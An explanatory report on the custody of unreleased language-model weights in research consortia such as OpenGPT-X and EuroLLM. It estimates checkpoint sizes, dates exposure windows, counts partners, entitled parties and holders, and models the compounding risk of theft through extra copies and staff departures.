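# Who Holds the Weights Before Release in Multi-Partner AI Training Consortia

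## What unreleased weights are and how to count who holds them

A large language model is a program that produces text, and almost everything it has learned is stored in a long list of numbers called its weights. In Europe and Japan, consortia of universities, research institutes and companies often train such models with public money. Examples include OpenGPT-X in Germany, the European projects EuroLLM, TrustLLM and OpenEuroLLM, and LLM-jp in Japan. The consortia usually plan to publish the weights for anyone to download. Until they do, the weights are unreleased, and some stay unreleased because the consortium withholds them. While weights are unreleased, more than one organisation may have a copy or be able to make one.

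Someone who has the weights file needs little else to use the model. According to RAND (2024), a US research organisation, a thief would also need the computing power to run the model, which costs very little compared with training it, and the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers), which the thief might work out from the weights. Consortia often start from a well-known architecture, as LLM-jp did when it based its first model on GPT-2, so the lack of an architecture is hardly an obstacle. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind that work, points out that an owner cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machine, and that further training can remove a model's learned refusals.

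RAND was writing about frontier models, the most capable of their time, and the stakes are lower for most consortium models. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (Ali, Fromm et al., 2024) reports that the tuned version of the OpenGPT-X model Teuken averaged 57.0% on tests in 21 European languages, compared with 56.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was free to download. Stealing Teuken's weights would therefore have offered little advantage over downloading Llama. That may not hold for larger models, and a consortium may well keep the same access habits when it trains them.

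A claim about who held the weights is documented if a contract, a log or the project's own account records it, and inferred if it follows from how the partners organised the work. Otherwise, who held them is unknown. Membership of a consortium does not prove that a partner held the weights. A consortium may also have had security controls that it did not publish, such as a named access list or a log of downloads.

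### Checkpoints and file sizes

Training adjusts the weights over days or weeks, and machines fail in that time, so the team saves copies, called checkpoints, as it goes. Some checkpoints contain only the weights, while others also include the data the training program needs to resume where it stopped.

The weights alone make a small file. Each weight, or parameter, takes 2 bytes in the usual 16-bit format, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB. That fits on a cheap USB stick, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about two minutes.

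A resumable checkpoint is several times larger, mostly because it includes data for the optimizer, the routine that decides how far to shift each weight at each step. The common optimizer, Adam, keeps two 4-byte running averages for every parameter, and the training program keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of each weight, for a total of 12 bytes per parameter. *TierCheck* (2026) also counts the 2-byte working copy, which brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter, or 98 GB for 7 billion parameters. The software in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) rebuilds the working copy after loading, so it stores only about 12 bytes per parameter, which would be 84 GB for a model of the same size.

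The rule of thumb of 16 bytes, or about 112 GB, is slightly too high for a saved file because it comes from *ZeRO* (2019), which counted the memory that a training run occupies. According to the breakdown in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), 2 of the 16 bytes are gradients, the corrections that the program recomputes at each step, and neither of the checkpoint accounts above includes them. The rule is still a fair upper estimate. *LayerCheck* (2026) reports a mean checkpoint of 106.6 GB for Qwen2.5-7B, and MLCommons, an industry benchmarking body, gives 105 GB for a model of 8 billion parameters, including 90 GB of optimizer state. For BLOOM, an open model of 176 billion parameters from 2022, Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* lists 2.3 TB for a full checkpoint and 329 GB for the 16-bit weights.

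The size and number of weight files both affect security. RAND assumed that frontier models fill terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Consortium models are far smaller. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model of 22.6 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 45 GB, and a transfer of that size could pass for ordinary research traffic. One training run can also leave many usable copies on the same disks. The Qwen run in *LayerCheck* left 1,692 checkpoints under default settings, about 180 TB in all, although it was an experiment on saving methods and most projects will keep far fewer.

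### From the training cluster to publication

*LLM-jp* (2024) describes in unusual detail where a checkpoint goes. The project trained its first 13-billion-parameter model on mdx, a cloud platform that 11 Japanese national organisations operate. Each project on mdx gets an isolated tenant with its own virtual machines, network and storage. A second organisation may still have access to the weights, because whoever runs the platform also runs the disks. Isolation keeps tenants apart from one another, but it is unknown whether the platform's administrators could read the files from this run. The training stopped several times and the team restarted it by hand, which suggests that resumable checkpoints were stored on those disks.

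The next step is to convert the weights, because training software stores them in its own layout and most outside tools expect the format of Hugging Face's Transformers library. LLM-jp made this conversion a standing task of its Model Building group. *Manacá-1B* (2026), from a Brazilian team that used LLM-jp's training software, describes a converter that separates matrices the training program had fused, renames the pieces and writes a 16-bit file. Mistakes in conversion are easy to make and hard to notice. The stock converter would have dropped some of the learned values and produced a model that loaded and wrote fluently but was subtly wrong. A separate fault in the converted tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model, held one test score at 25.0. The score rose to 45.3 after the team found the fault.

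Conversion matters for custody because it makes a second complete copy of the weights. This copy is more portable because it leaves out the optimizer data and works with ordinary tools. Teams that find faults probably convert again and leave further copies behind, though this is an inference. The French project behind *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) published both intermediate checkpoints in the Transformers format and full checkpoints, with optimizer states, in the training software's format, so outsiders can compare the two.

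At this stage the file is a base model, which has finished its main training but has not yet been tuned to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the people who do it normally need to read all of them. LLM-jp's Model Building group is documented to have handed its base model to a separate Fine-tuning and Evaluation group, but it is unknown which members of that second group could read the file, who employed them, and whether the file left mdx. *EuroLLM-22B* names one program for the main training (a version of Megatron-LM) and another for fine-tuning (Axolotl), so someone very likely converted the file in between. This does not show whether a different organisation did the fine-tuning.

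A weights file is most likely to be copied to another site for evaluation. Ali and colleagues thank the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, a German association, for computing time on JUWELS, a machine at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, and TU Dresden for the facilities where they ran automatic evaluations. The two sites are documented, and we can strongly infer that Dresden had a copy of the weights, because evaluating a model on local machines normally requires having it there. Dresden may have received more than one checkpoint. The paper plots test results from 0.99 trillion training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to the final 6 trillion, so somebody was evaluating checkpoints taken throughout the run.

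Last, the consortium uploads the files to a public host. If it uploads them privately before the announced date, the hosting company becomes one more organisation with a copy.

### The exposure window

The exposure window, the period during which a theft would matter, runs from the first useful checkpoint to public release. It ends at release because, as RAND points out, securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. If the consortium never releases the weights, the window has no end.

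A model's release date is easy to find, but deciding when its pre-release window opened takes judgement. LLM-jp began training in earnest around the end of August 2023, the 13-billion-parameter run took 26 days, and the model came out on 20 October. Its window was at most about seven weeks, of which no more than three or four came after training had finished. Teuken shows why the opening is hard to date. OpenGPT-X first planned to stop at 3 trillion tokens and later decided to go on to 6 trillion, so a checkpoint that met the original plan for a finished model already existed halfway through the eventual run.

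A release also closes the window only for the files it includes. LLM-jp trained seven experimental models, five with 7 billion parameters and two with 13 billion, before adopting one of them as version 2.0. The window is still open for the other six, and for any intermediate checkpoints left out of the release, unless someone has published or deleted them.

### Four counts that are easy to confuse

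Consortia advertise their membership, which they count in partners or participants. A partner is an organisation that has signed up to the project, and a participant is an individual who takes part. LLM-jp grew from about 30 researchers in May 2023 to more than 1,500 participants in June 2024. A project website, press release or grant record is enough to establish these numbers, but they don't show who holds the weights. A partner may only collect text or run workshops, and most of LLM-jp's participants could have attended every monthly meeting without seeing a checkpoint.

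Entitled parties are the organisations with a contractual right to obtain the weights, whether or not they have used it. They can be identified from the consortium's contracts. The grant agreement binds the funded partners to the public funder, and the consortium agreement settles ownership, access and confidentiality among the partners. EU research contracts also contain access rights, which let one partner use another's results or prior knowledge. Standard templates show only what partners usually agree, so the signed text is needed to establish what a given consortium agreed.

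Another group to count is the people whose accounts can read the files. The technical evidence for this count is the permissions on the storage directory, the membership list of the user group that owns it, and the list of administrators who can override both. This evidence needs a date because people join and leave. Consortia seldom have a reason to publish such lists, and the number can be larger than outsiders expect. Nevo said in 2024 that even at the AI companies he thought most serious about security, hundreds of people had access to the weights. The count excludes accounts that can only send the model questions and receive answers.

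Holders are the organisations that have a copy of the weights or whose staff can make one. Transfer logs, an inventory of copies or a signed confirmation of deletion would show how many there are. Outsiders mostly have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a paper's note on where its authors trained and tested the model. Author lists are weak evidence, because people can earn credit without having access to the weights. The Teuken paper lists eight affiliations, but some of its authors may have contributed only data or writing.

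A hypothetical project shows how much the counts can differ. Ten partners sign up, and the consortium agreement entitles eight of them to the weights. Twenty-five people, employed by four of the partners, have accounts that can read the checkpoint directory at a national computing centre, which is not a partner. If the centre's administrators can also read the directory, the project has five holders, including the centre, which has no entitlement to the weights. At least four of the entitled partners have no access to the directory.

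### How the risk adds up

Suppose that each holder has a chance *p* of losing the weights to a thief within a year, and that the holders' fortunes are independent. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the rates differ, the overall risk is 1 minus the product of the separate chances of safety, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)⋯. All the rates in the table are invented for illustration.

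| Holders and yearly rates | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 holder at 1% | 1.0% |
| 5 holders at 1% | 4.9% |
| 10 holders at 1% | 9.6% |
| 20 holders at 1% | 18.2% |
| 1 holder at 10%, 9 at 0.5% | 14.0% |
| 10 holders at 0.5% | 4.9% |

In the fifth row, one careless holder accounts for most of the risk. Halving the rates of the nine careful holders would lower the total only from 14% to 12%, while bringing the careless one up to their standard would lower it to 4.9%. A consortium therefore can't judge its risk well from its average level of security.

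Risk grows with time much as it does with the number of holders. If each of ten holders carries a 1% risk per year, their combined risk is about 1.4% over 50 days and about 26% over three years. On these assumptions, the cumulative risk keeps growing when a model is withheld but every copy stays in place.

Nevo applied the same reasoning to people. If a company gives 50 employees full access and is 98% confident in each, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is a little over one third. He called the estimate "somewhat simplistic" and used it to argue for giving fewer people access.

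The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the partners' risks are independent. Partners share software, login systems and staff, so one flaw can expose several of them at once. In the extreme case, if a single shared flaw with a 1% chance of exploitation were the only way into all ten holders, the chance of a theft would be 1%, not the 9.6% calculated under independence. If each holder's individual risk is fixed, such overlap lowers the total risk. But links between partners can also raise the individual risks, because an intruder at one partner may find a way into the next. It is unknown which effect is larger in any real consortium.

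Extra accounts on one cluster also differ from extra copies. Ten people who read the same file at one computing centre share one set of defences and can be recorded in one log, and the centre can close their accounts in an afternoon. A copy at another site adds administrators, backups and weaknesses, and nobody can be sure of recalling it. Suppose, again with invented rates, that each site has a 1% yearly chance of a break-in and each account a 0.1% chance of misuse. The yearly chance of at least one incident is then about 2% for one site with ten accounts and about 10.5% for ten sites with one account each, although the same number of people have access.

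## OpenGPT-X: ten partners and a base model that was withheld

OpenGPT-X was a German project to train large language models for European languages and publish them as open source. It ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with about €14 million from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action, according to *OpenGPT-X*, a page by Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the two Fraunhofer research institutes that led the project. The funding came through a competition for Gaia-X, a European scheme for sharing data between organisations under common rules. The main product was Teuken-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that the partners trained from scratch on text in all 24 official EU languages.

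### The ten partners

Five of the ten partners are research organisations: the Fraunhofer institutes IAIS and IIS, the Jülich research centre, TU Dresden, and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Three are companies: the hosting firm IONOS, the language-model developer Aleph Alpha, and the insurance software maker ControlExpert. The last two are the broadcaster WDR and the German AI Association, an industry body.

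OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken 7B-base-v0.6*, the description that accompanies the published file, lists only Fraunhofer, Jülich, TU Dresden and DFKI as developers. These four are five of the ten partners, because Fraunhofer appears twice in the partner list. The card also sorts 39 named people by task and employer, which is much better evidence than a list of authors. The table shows how many of them worked on training and evaluation, the two tasks most likely to require the weights.

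| Partner | Documented role | Training team | Evaluation team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer IAIS | Joint lead, data, training, evaluation | 5 | 2 |
| Fraunhofer IIS | Joint lead, data, evaluation | 0 | 1 |
| Jülich | Supercomputer, training | 3 | 0 |
| TU Dresden | Second computing centre, training, evaluation | 2 | 1 |
| DFKI | Data, evaluation | 0 | 1 |
| IONOS | A machine for processing data | 0 | 0 |
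| Aleph Alpha | One co-author of the Teuken paper | 0 | 0 |
| ControlExpert | Prototype applications | 0 | 0 |
| WDR | Prototype applications | 0 | 0 |
| German AI Association | Not described | 0 | 0 |

These fifteen people are the closest thing to a public count of accounts that could read the weights. The true number could be higher, because the card does not list the system administrators at the computing centres, or lower, because someone can write a test for a model without opening its weights file.

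### Training at Jülich

*Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (Penke, John et al., 2025) describes how users accessed the machine. A user obtained a Jülich account through a web portal, and the centre tied it to a compute project, an allocation of machine time that the consortium had to win each year in a national competition. The user then logged in over SSH, an encrypted remote connection, and submitted jobs to a queue.

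Access to the machine therefore required a named account and project membership, both of which are security controls. How well they protected the weights depends on the permissions inside the compute project, which are unknown. Every account in the project may have been able to read the checkpoint directory, or only the training team's accounts may have. Penke and colleagues describe no control specific to weights, but they were writing about speed and reliability, so the omission is weak evidence that no such control existed.

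The run must have produced many resumable checkpoints, because the scripts saved one at regular intervals and whenever the scheduler reported an error. Jülich stops any job after 24 hours, so the team chained jobs together, each starting from the last checkpoint. Ali and colleagues report about 812,000 GPU hours of training on at most 1,024 GPUs. If most of those hours went into one run, it lasted about a month or more and restarted from a checkpoint dozens of times.

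It is unknown how many of those files survived. The project had about 800 TB of working storage at Jülich, enough for thousands of resumable checkpoints of this size, but that storage also had to hold training data and experiments. It filled up repeatedly, and users got help deleting files they no longer needed. These deletions were meant to free up space and probably removed many old checkpoints.

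VAST Data, a storage supplier outside the consortium, may also have had access to the files. The project tested the company's storage, and Penke and colleagues report that the fast storage they tried was especially good for saving checkpoints. They do not say whether the VAST test used real Teuken checkpoints or whether the company's staff could read the disks.

Jülich is the one documented holder before release. The training checkpoints sat on its storage, and its own staff belonged to the training team.

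### Other likely holders

The evaluation at TU Dresden implies a second copy of the weights. The account from Jülich strengthens that inference because it shows that a copy would have been easy to move. Administrators set up a high-speed link for large transfers between the two centres, and the project merged its setup instructions for both sites so that users could move training work between them. A research engineer at TU Dresden's computing centre describes working on the pipelines and benchmarks for evaluating the models on a personal project page, *OpenGPT-X*.

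The presence of a copy in Dresden doesn't establish whose employees used it. Flores-Herr, a speaker on the Telekom MMS podcast *KI 'Made in Germany'*, heads the Dresden site of Fraunhofer IAIS, and another speaker says that many of the project's technical staff worked there. People from two partners may therefore have used the same files on TU Dresden's machines. If so, the number of sites would differ from the number of employers, and a complete custody record would need to include both.

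Fraunhofer IAIS almost certainly held the weights. It supplied half of the training team and, after the first release, handled outside requests for the base model, which it could hardly have done without a copy or the means to make one. The evidence is weaker for Fraunhofer IIS and DFKI, which each had one person on the evaluation team. They may have run the model on their own machines or only contributed test questions.

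Of the ten partners, one is documented as having had the weights, two are strongly inferred to have had them, and two possibly had them. Whether the other five had them is unknown, and the evidence varies considerably among those five.

IONOS's documented contribution came before training. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) thanks the company for a machine on which the team developed its data pipelines and processed many of its curated datasets, neither of which requires model weights. Penke and colleagues also name IONOS among the partners whose computing resources the project combined, but they don't say that any model ran on IONOS's resources.

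It is harder to tell whether Aleph Alpha had Teuken checkpoints before release. One of its employees co-authored the Teuken paper, but the model card's list of people by team does not include him. The company also had a rival model of about the same size, Pharia-1-LLM-7B, which Ali and colleagues tested against Teuken. A partner that trains its own models would learn more from another team's checkpoints than a broadcaster would, but has less need of them as a finished product, and neither point shows that Aleph Alpha had any.

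### Prototypes before the release

WDR and ControlExpert joined as application partners. Flores-Herr says in the podcast that the project was also tasked with using the trained models in prototypes, and he names these two as examples of the business partners. DFKI's *OpenGPT-X* also describes prototypes by industrial partners and adds that the project considered productive use "from the very first development step".

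The project published its first Teuken models in late November 2024, almost 35 months into its 39-month run. The application partners either did their work with Teuken in the last four months, used a pre-release version, or built their prototypes on other models and switched later. Judging only from these dates, it is plausible that they used a pre-release version for at least part of the work.

A partner could have used a pre-release prototype without holding the weights, for example if Fraunhofer ran the model and WDR's software queried it over a network. WDR would have held the weights if it had installed the model on its own servers, for instance to keep editorial material in-house. The sources don't show which arrangement the partners used.

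A company outside the consortium was also in contact with the team before release. A manager at Telekom MMS, a software subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, says in the podcast that his firm met the Fraunhofer team through an unrelated audio transcription project, perhaps half a year before publication. Training was then in its final stages, and the team was already discussing how to release the model. He does not say that Telekom received any weights. His recollection helps date the exposure window, because if training was nearly over by about May 2024, a useful checkpoint had probably existed for at least six months when the first models came out.

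### The cooperation agreement

German ministries generally require the partners in a joint research project to sign a cooperation agreement. Like the consortium agreement in an EU project, it sets out, among other things, who may use the results during the project and afterwards. That clause would decide how many of the ten OpenGPT-X partners were entitled parties. Its wording is unknown, so the number is also unknown and could be as high as ten, even if only three partners ever handled the file.

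The partners wrote their proposal in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. If they signed the agreement around the start of the project, it may well treat model weights like any other research result, with no special rule on copying them, though this is only a guess based on the date.

The partners' final reports are the most promising source on who ran pre-release versions. The German National Library of Science and Technology (TIB) catalogues at least one of them. Its record, *BMWK-Verbundprojekt*, gives a sub-project's title but has no abstract, so it does not show which partner wrote the report or what that partner did with the model. A final report might also describe how the partners divided up the results, but it is less likely to reproduce the agreement.

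A second set of contracts may apply, because Ali and colleagues acknowledge funding from TrustLLM, an EU project with its own partners and its own rules on access to results. In the acknowledgement, they do not say which part of the Teuken work that money paid for, or whether TrustLLM's partners had any claim to the weights.

### Publishing one version and withholding another

Silicon Saxony's *TU Dresden* (2024) dates the release announcement to 26 November 2024. The project published two instruction-tuned versions of Teuken, both numbered 0.4. One was for research only. The other carried the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and was tuned without some data whose terms did not allow such use. According to Fraunhofer IAIS, the research version scores one to two percent higher on benchmarks.

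The project did not publish the base model underneath the instruct models, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Fraunhofer IAIS explains that base models are particularly prone to producing inappropriate, offensive or harmful content, but can be developed into powerful specialised models if used responsibly. Companies and others who wanted the base model could write to an e-mail address so that its use could be "coordinated and supported". OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken-7B-instruct-commercial-v0.4* gives the same address and says the base model is available on request. The end of the Fraunhofer page mentions a "release" of base version 0.4, but this is probably a slip, because it contradicts both the page's own explanation and the model card.

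Neither page describes a screening procedure or contract for these requests, or mentions an identity check, a statement of purpose, a licence or a promise not to pass the file on. Fraunhofer may have asked for some of these by e-mail, and its mention of coordinating use suggests at least a conversation with each applicant. The same page offers to adapt Teuken to a company's needs, so the purpose of that conversation may have been as much to find customers as to prevent misuse. It is unknown how many people requested the file or how many received it.

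Releasing weights on request adds a new holder outside the consortium with each approval. Recipients would have held the unreleased weights under whatever terms the e-mails set, and the list of partners would no longer have capped the number of copies.

Withholding the base model was a modest precaution. It kept a version with no instruction tuning away from casual users, and the team had reason to worry about that version. Ali and colleagues write that the model still had room for improvement on toxicity after the first stage of filtering. But a determined user could freely download and retrain the tuned version, or use a comparable public base model. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.8% on tests in 21 European languages, while even the later Teuken base model averaged 52.0%.

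### The later base model

The project later published a base model, version 0.6, trained on 6 trillion tokens. According to its model card, it is designed for private, non-commercial, research and educational use. The card has no release date, but a Fraunhofer IAIS page advertising webinars in May and June 2025 still mentions only version 0.4, which suggests that version 0.6 appeared around then or later.

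OpenGPT-X gives no reason on the card for publishing this base model after withholding the earlier one. The team may have considered the later model safer, because Ali and colleagues say they applied an extra filter for adult content to the last 2 trillion tokens, the same tokens that separate the two versions. But the toxicity scores in the paper are for tuned models, so they do not show how much the filter improved the base model, and the new card still warns of offensive and harmful output.

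The release of version 0.6 left little reason to steal version 0.4, because anyone could now download a base model from the same line with more training. The exposure window for version 0.4 formally stayed open, because its file remained unpublished. A company might still have preferred the older model, since the newer one is not meant for commercial use. It is unknown whether Fraunhofer allowed commercial use of the copies it sent out on request.

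### What the partners kept

In its release announcement, *Multilingual and Open Source*, Fraunhofer IAIS said that the project's technology would give the partners a basis for training their own models in future. It mentioned tools for processing large amounts of text, methods for efficient training and a tokenizer that handles European languages more efficiently. A partner could use all of these to train a new model without ever having had Teuken's weights. The announcement is good evidence that the partners shared know-how, but it doesn't show whether they shared checkpoints.

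The consortium produced weights that it did not release. After 2.85 trillion tokens, the team split the run in two and trained both branches to 3 trillion, one on educational English text and the other on the original mixture. The educational branch did better, so the team continued with that kind of data. It also tried three ways of setting the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the weights is, before choosing one for the second half of training. Before these experiments, it had tested 13 design changes on smaller models with 2.6 billion parameters. The discarded branches and test models would be of little use to a thief, and it is unknown whether anyone deleted them.

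A partner that kept the resumable checkpoints could continue the original training run where it stopped, while an outsider with the published 16-bit files would have to rebuild the optimizer data from scratch. This is more a convenience than a decisive advantage, since people routinely train published models further without the original optimizer data.

Flores-Herr says in the podcast that Teuken was only the beginning for Fraunhofer, which had obtained more computing time and planned larger models, smaller ones and models that reason step by step. DFKI's page lists a paper on Occiglot, another family of European models, among the project's publications. Four of that paper's authors also worked on Teuken, so people carried experience between the two efforts, but this overlap isn't evidence that they shared weights.

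The model cards list two members of the data team as former DFKI employees. Neither appears on the training or evaluation teams, so there is no particular reason to think they could read checkpoints. Federal funding ended on 31 March 2025, and the sources do not record who then became responsible for closing the remaining accounts or for the files still on the disks at Jülich and Dresden.

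## EuroLLM: the listed partners and the authors' changing employers

EuroLLM is a series of language models for the 24 official EU languages and 11 others. Universities, research institutes and companies built it, partly with money from UTTER, a translation and transcription project under the EU's Horizon Europe research programme. The team published a model with 1.7 billion parameters in 2024, one with 9 billion on 9 December 2024, and one with 22 billion in December 2025. It released base models at the two larger sizes, so there was no lasting decision to withhold weights, unlike with Teuken's first base model. The difficulty is that many authors changed employers during the series, and a company central to the work changed owners.

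### Training in Barcelona

*EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports training on about 4 trillion tokens with 400 Nvidia H100 GPUs of MareNostrum 5, the supercomputer at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. UTTER's *Model Card for EuroLLM-22B* gives the same machine, GPU count and token count. The centre does not appear in the partner lists, but the training checkpoints must have been on its storage, where its administrators could probably read them. It is unknown who else could read them.

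Neither technical report attributes training, tuning or evaluation to particular organisations. The 9B report marks seven of its 17 authors as core contributors, and five of those seven worked at Unbabel, a translation company in Lisbon, or had done the work while employed there. At least one of the five could very likely read the checkpoints. But they may have done all their work on MareNostrum 5, so this does not show that Unbabel kept a copy on its own machines.

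For the 22B model, the work seems to have shifted towards universities. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* describes two doctoral students in its laboratory working with Miguel Moura Ramos and Duarte Alves of the Lisbon team. One student is employed by Artefact and the other by Diabolocom, both under CIFRE contracts, a French arrangement in which a company employs a student who does research in a public laboratory. Such a student belongs to two institutions from the first day, and if the student can read a checkpoint, a list of accounts is not enough to show whether the company can too.

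The upload records on Hugging Face are better evidence of possession, because uploading a file requires access to it. The team uploaded two previews of the 22B model before the final version. The account that uploaded the base model, UTTER's *EuroLLM-22B-Preview*, is in the name of Duarte Alves, whose only affiliations in the 9B report are Lisbon's Instituto Superior Técnico and Instituto de Telecomunicações. The Lisbon group therefore almost certainly held unreleased 22B weights. The account that uploaded the tuned model, UTTER's *EuroLLM-22B-Instruct-Preview*, appears to belong to Nuno Guerreiro, who is affiliated in the 9B report with Unbabel, the Lisbon institutes and CentraleSupélec. Any of these three could have held the weights through him, depending on whose machine he used and in which role.

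Martins and colleagues also used earlier, unfinished EuroLLM checkpoints to write some of the instructions and answers for tuning the 9B model and to translate others, so whoever ran those jobs needed a working copy of the weights. The team tried three data mixtures for the last phase of the 9B run and kept one. This left two discarded versions of a nearly finished model, and it is unknown whether anyone deleted them.

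### Partners on the announcements, employers on the papers

The list of partners differs between sources. The University of Edinburgh's announcement of the 22B model on 16 December 2025 named five partners after the word "including", which leaves room for others. The model card lists ten developers, and CentraleSupélec's announcement lists eleven organisations. None of these documents identifies which organisations signed the UTTER contract. The table compares the three lists with the authors' affiliations in the two technical reports.

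| Organisation | On a partner or developer list for the 22B launch | Affiliation in the 9B report, June 2025 | Affiliation in the 22B report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instituto Superior Técnico, Instituto de Telecomunicações | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| University of Edinburgh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CentraleSupélec, Paris-Saclay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sorbonne University | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aveni, Diabolocom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
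| Artefact Research Center | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unbabel | Yes | Yes | Only in a note on past employment |
| University of Amsterdam, Naver Labs | Yes | No | No |
| Carnegie Mellon University | No | Yes | Yes |
| Illuin Technology, Equall | No | Yes | No |
| Acolad, OutSystems, Sword Health, TransPerfect | No | No | Yes |

Amsterdam and Naver Labs are on all three lists, but neither has an author on either report. They may have contributed to other parts of UTTER, and there is no public sign that they held EuroLLM weights. Carnegie Mellon is on none of the lists, but one core contributor to the 9B model was affiliated with both Carnegie Mellon and Lisbon. An access list built from the announcements would therefore include two organisations with no visible need for the weights and leave out one whose researcher probably used them.

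### What happened to Unbabel

On 22 August 2025, TransPerfect, a translation company based in New York, announced that it had bought Unbabel (TransPerfect, 2025). Unbabel's chief executive stayed to oversee the integration. The announcement is mostly about TowerLLM, Unbabel's own translation model, and COMET, its tool for scoring translations, and does not mention EuroLLM. The EuroLLM announcements of December 2025 still name Unbabel as a partner and do not mention the new owner.

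The 9B report lists 17 authors, eight of whom had a connection to Unbabel. Seven gave the company as a current affiliation, and the eighth, Pedro Martins, had done the work while employed there, according to a note. The 22B report lists all eight again, but Unbabel is no longer among the affiliations. Four companies are included that were on neither the earlier report nor the partner lists: Acolad, another translation company; OutSystems, which makes software development tools; Sword Health, a digital health company; and TransPerfect.

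Most, and probably all, of the people at these four companies came from Unbabel. *EuroLLM-22B* lists only two authors who were not on the 9B report, one from the Lisbon team and one from Artefact, so the people at the four companies must have worked on the earlier model. The 22B report also repeats the note about work done while at Unbabel.

The dates of the moves are only roughly known. Pedro Martins had left Unbabel by June 2025, before the sale. The others seem to have changed affiliation between June 2025 and February 2026, but it is unknown who left before the sale, because of it, or only after the 22B model was public. The TransPerfect affiliation may not reflect a move, since an Unbabel employee could have kept the same job under the new parent company.

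After these changes, an access list from the start of the project would still have included people who had left and would have omitted the 22B report's two new authors. For people with two affiliations, the right correction isn't obvious. Three of the seven authors still listed at Unbabel in June 2025 also had a Lisbon research affiliation. If one of them left the company but kept the academic post, there could be a good reason to leave their account open, although any copy of the weights on a company laptop should stay with the company or be deleted.

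The affiliations do not show that Acolad, OutSystems or Sword Health ever had the weights, because a company that hires a researcher gains their know-how but not necessarily the model files. Authors often list their employer at the time of publication, and the note about Unbabel points to work that at least some of them did before moving.

TransPerfect's case is different because it bought Unbabel as well as employing one or more of the authors. The announcement does not describe the legal form of the deal. If TransPerfect bought Unbabel's shares, the usual way to buy a whole company, Unbabel would have remained the same legal party to its contracts and kept whatever files and rights it had. The number of entitled parties would not have changed, but a company outside the consortium would have controlled one of them. TransPerfect may therefore hold unreleased 22B weights, but only if Unbabel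 had a copy or working access on the day of the sale, which is unknown.

According to Essential Business' *US's TransPerfect acquires Unbabel*, Unbabel's chief executive said he had negotiated with three or four potential buyers before the sale. Buyers commonly inspect a company's technology before making an offer, but there is no evidence that any of them saw EuroLLM files.

### How long the 22B weights were unreleased

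The technical report gives no start or end date for the 22B training run, but a rough calculation sets a minimum length. Training a model of this type takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which for 22.6 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens comes to

6 × 22.6 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹² ≈ 5.4 × 10²³ operations.

If each of the 400 GPUs sustained 400 trillion operations per second, a good but realistic rate for an H100, the run would have taken about 39 days. At half that rate, it would have taken about 78 days. Interruptions or waiting for the machine would have added time.

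The tuned preview went online in about June 2025, and the base preview followed in about October. These dates are approximate because Hugging Face shows the age of an upload in whole months. According to the technical report, the tuned preview and the final model started from similar base models, each trained on about 4 trillion tokens. The first complete 22B run had therefore probably begun by April 2025, and a useful base checkpoint existed by June. If the base preview was the model underneath the tuned preview, its exposure window lasted at least four months, and probably five or more if we count good checkpoints from before training ended. The sale of Unbabel fell inside that window.

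For the final version, the team extended the amount of text the model can handle at once to 32,000 tokens and tuned it on a new dataset. They published it on 14 December 2025 with a launch post, also titled *EuroLLM-22B*. The tuned model must have been finished after the June preview, so this version's window between completion and release was at most about six months. It could have been only a few weeks, because we don't know when the team finished tuning.

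A thief would have gained little by taking the weights in either window. By the time of the sale, anyone could download the tuned preview. The final version scored higher than the preview on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning (50.8 against 43.0), and on a coding test (53.9 against 43.1), but lower on a test of common sense (69.7 against 74.3). Qwen-3-14B, a smaller model that was free to download, scored 71.1 on MMLU-Pro. EuroLLM was strongest at translation, which would have given a company such as Acolad or TransPerfect the most reason to want it. But the freely available Gemma-3-27B matched it, at 84.0 to 83.9, on one set of translations between English and other EU languages.

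### Removing access when people leave

The simplest control for these changes would be to close a person's account, or at least remove them from the group that can read the checkpoints, on the day their role ends. This is harder in a consortium than in a single company because the employer knows when someone leaves, but the computing centre controls the account. The centre may not hear about the departure unless a partner has a duty to report it. A regular review, in which each partner confirms its current list of names every month or quarter, would catch departures that nobody reported.

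People who leave a project can also keep access to the machine through another project. EuroHPC JU, the public body that allocates time on Europe's shared supercomputers, has a page titled *Tower-v3* that describes a separate allocation on MareNostrum 5 to build on Unbabel's Tower models. The allocation ran from May 2025 to May 2026, through the change of owner. The page does not list the account holders. If some of them had also worked on EuroLLM, they could have had a legitimate reason to keep logging in after leaving the EuroLLM team, and only the permissions on EuroLLM's directory would have kept them from its checkpoints.

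Closing an account does not delete copies that someone has already made. A partner that leaves, or a person who changes jobs, would need to return or delete all copies, including those in backups, rented cloud storage and private uploads to a model host, and confirm this in writing. A transfer log would show which copies to ask about, and without one the confirmation depends on the memory of someone who may already have left.

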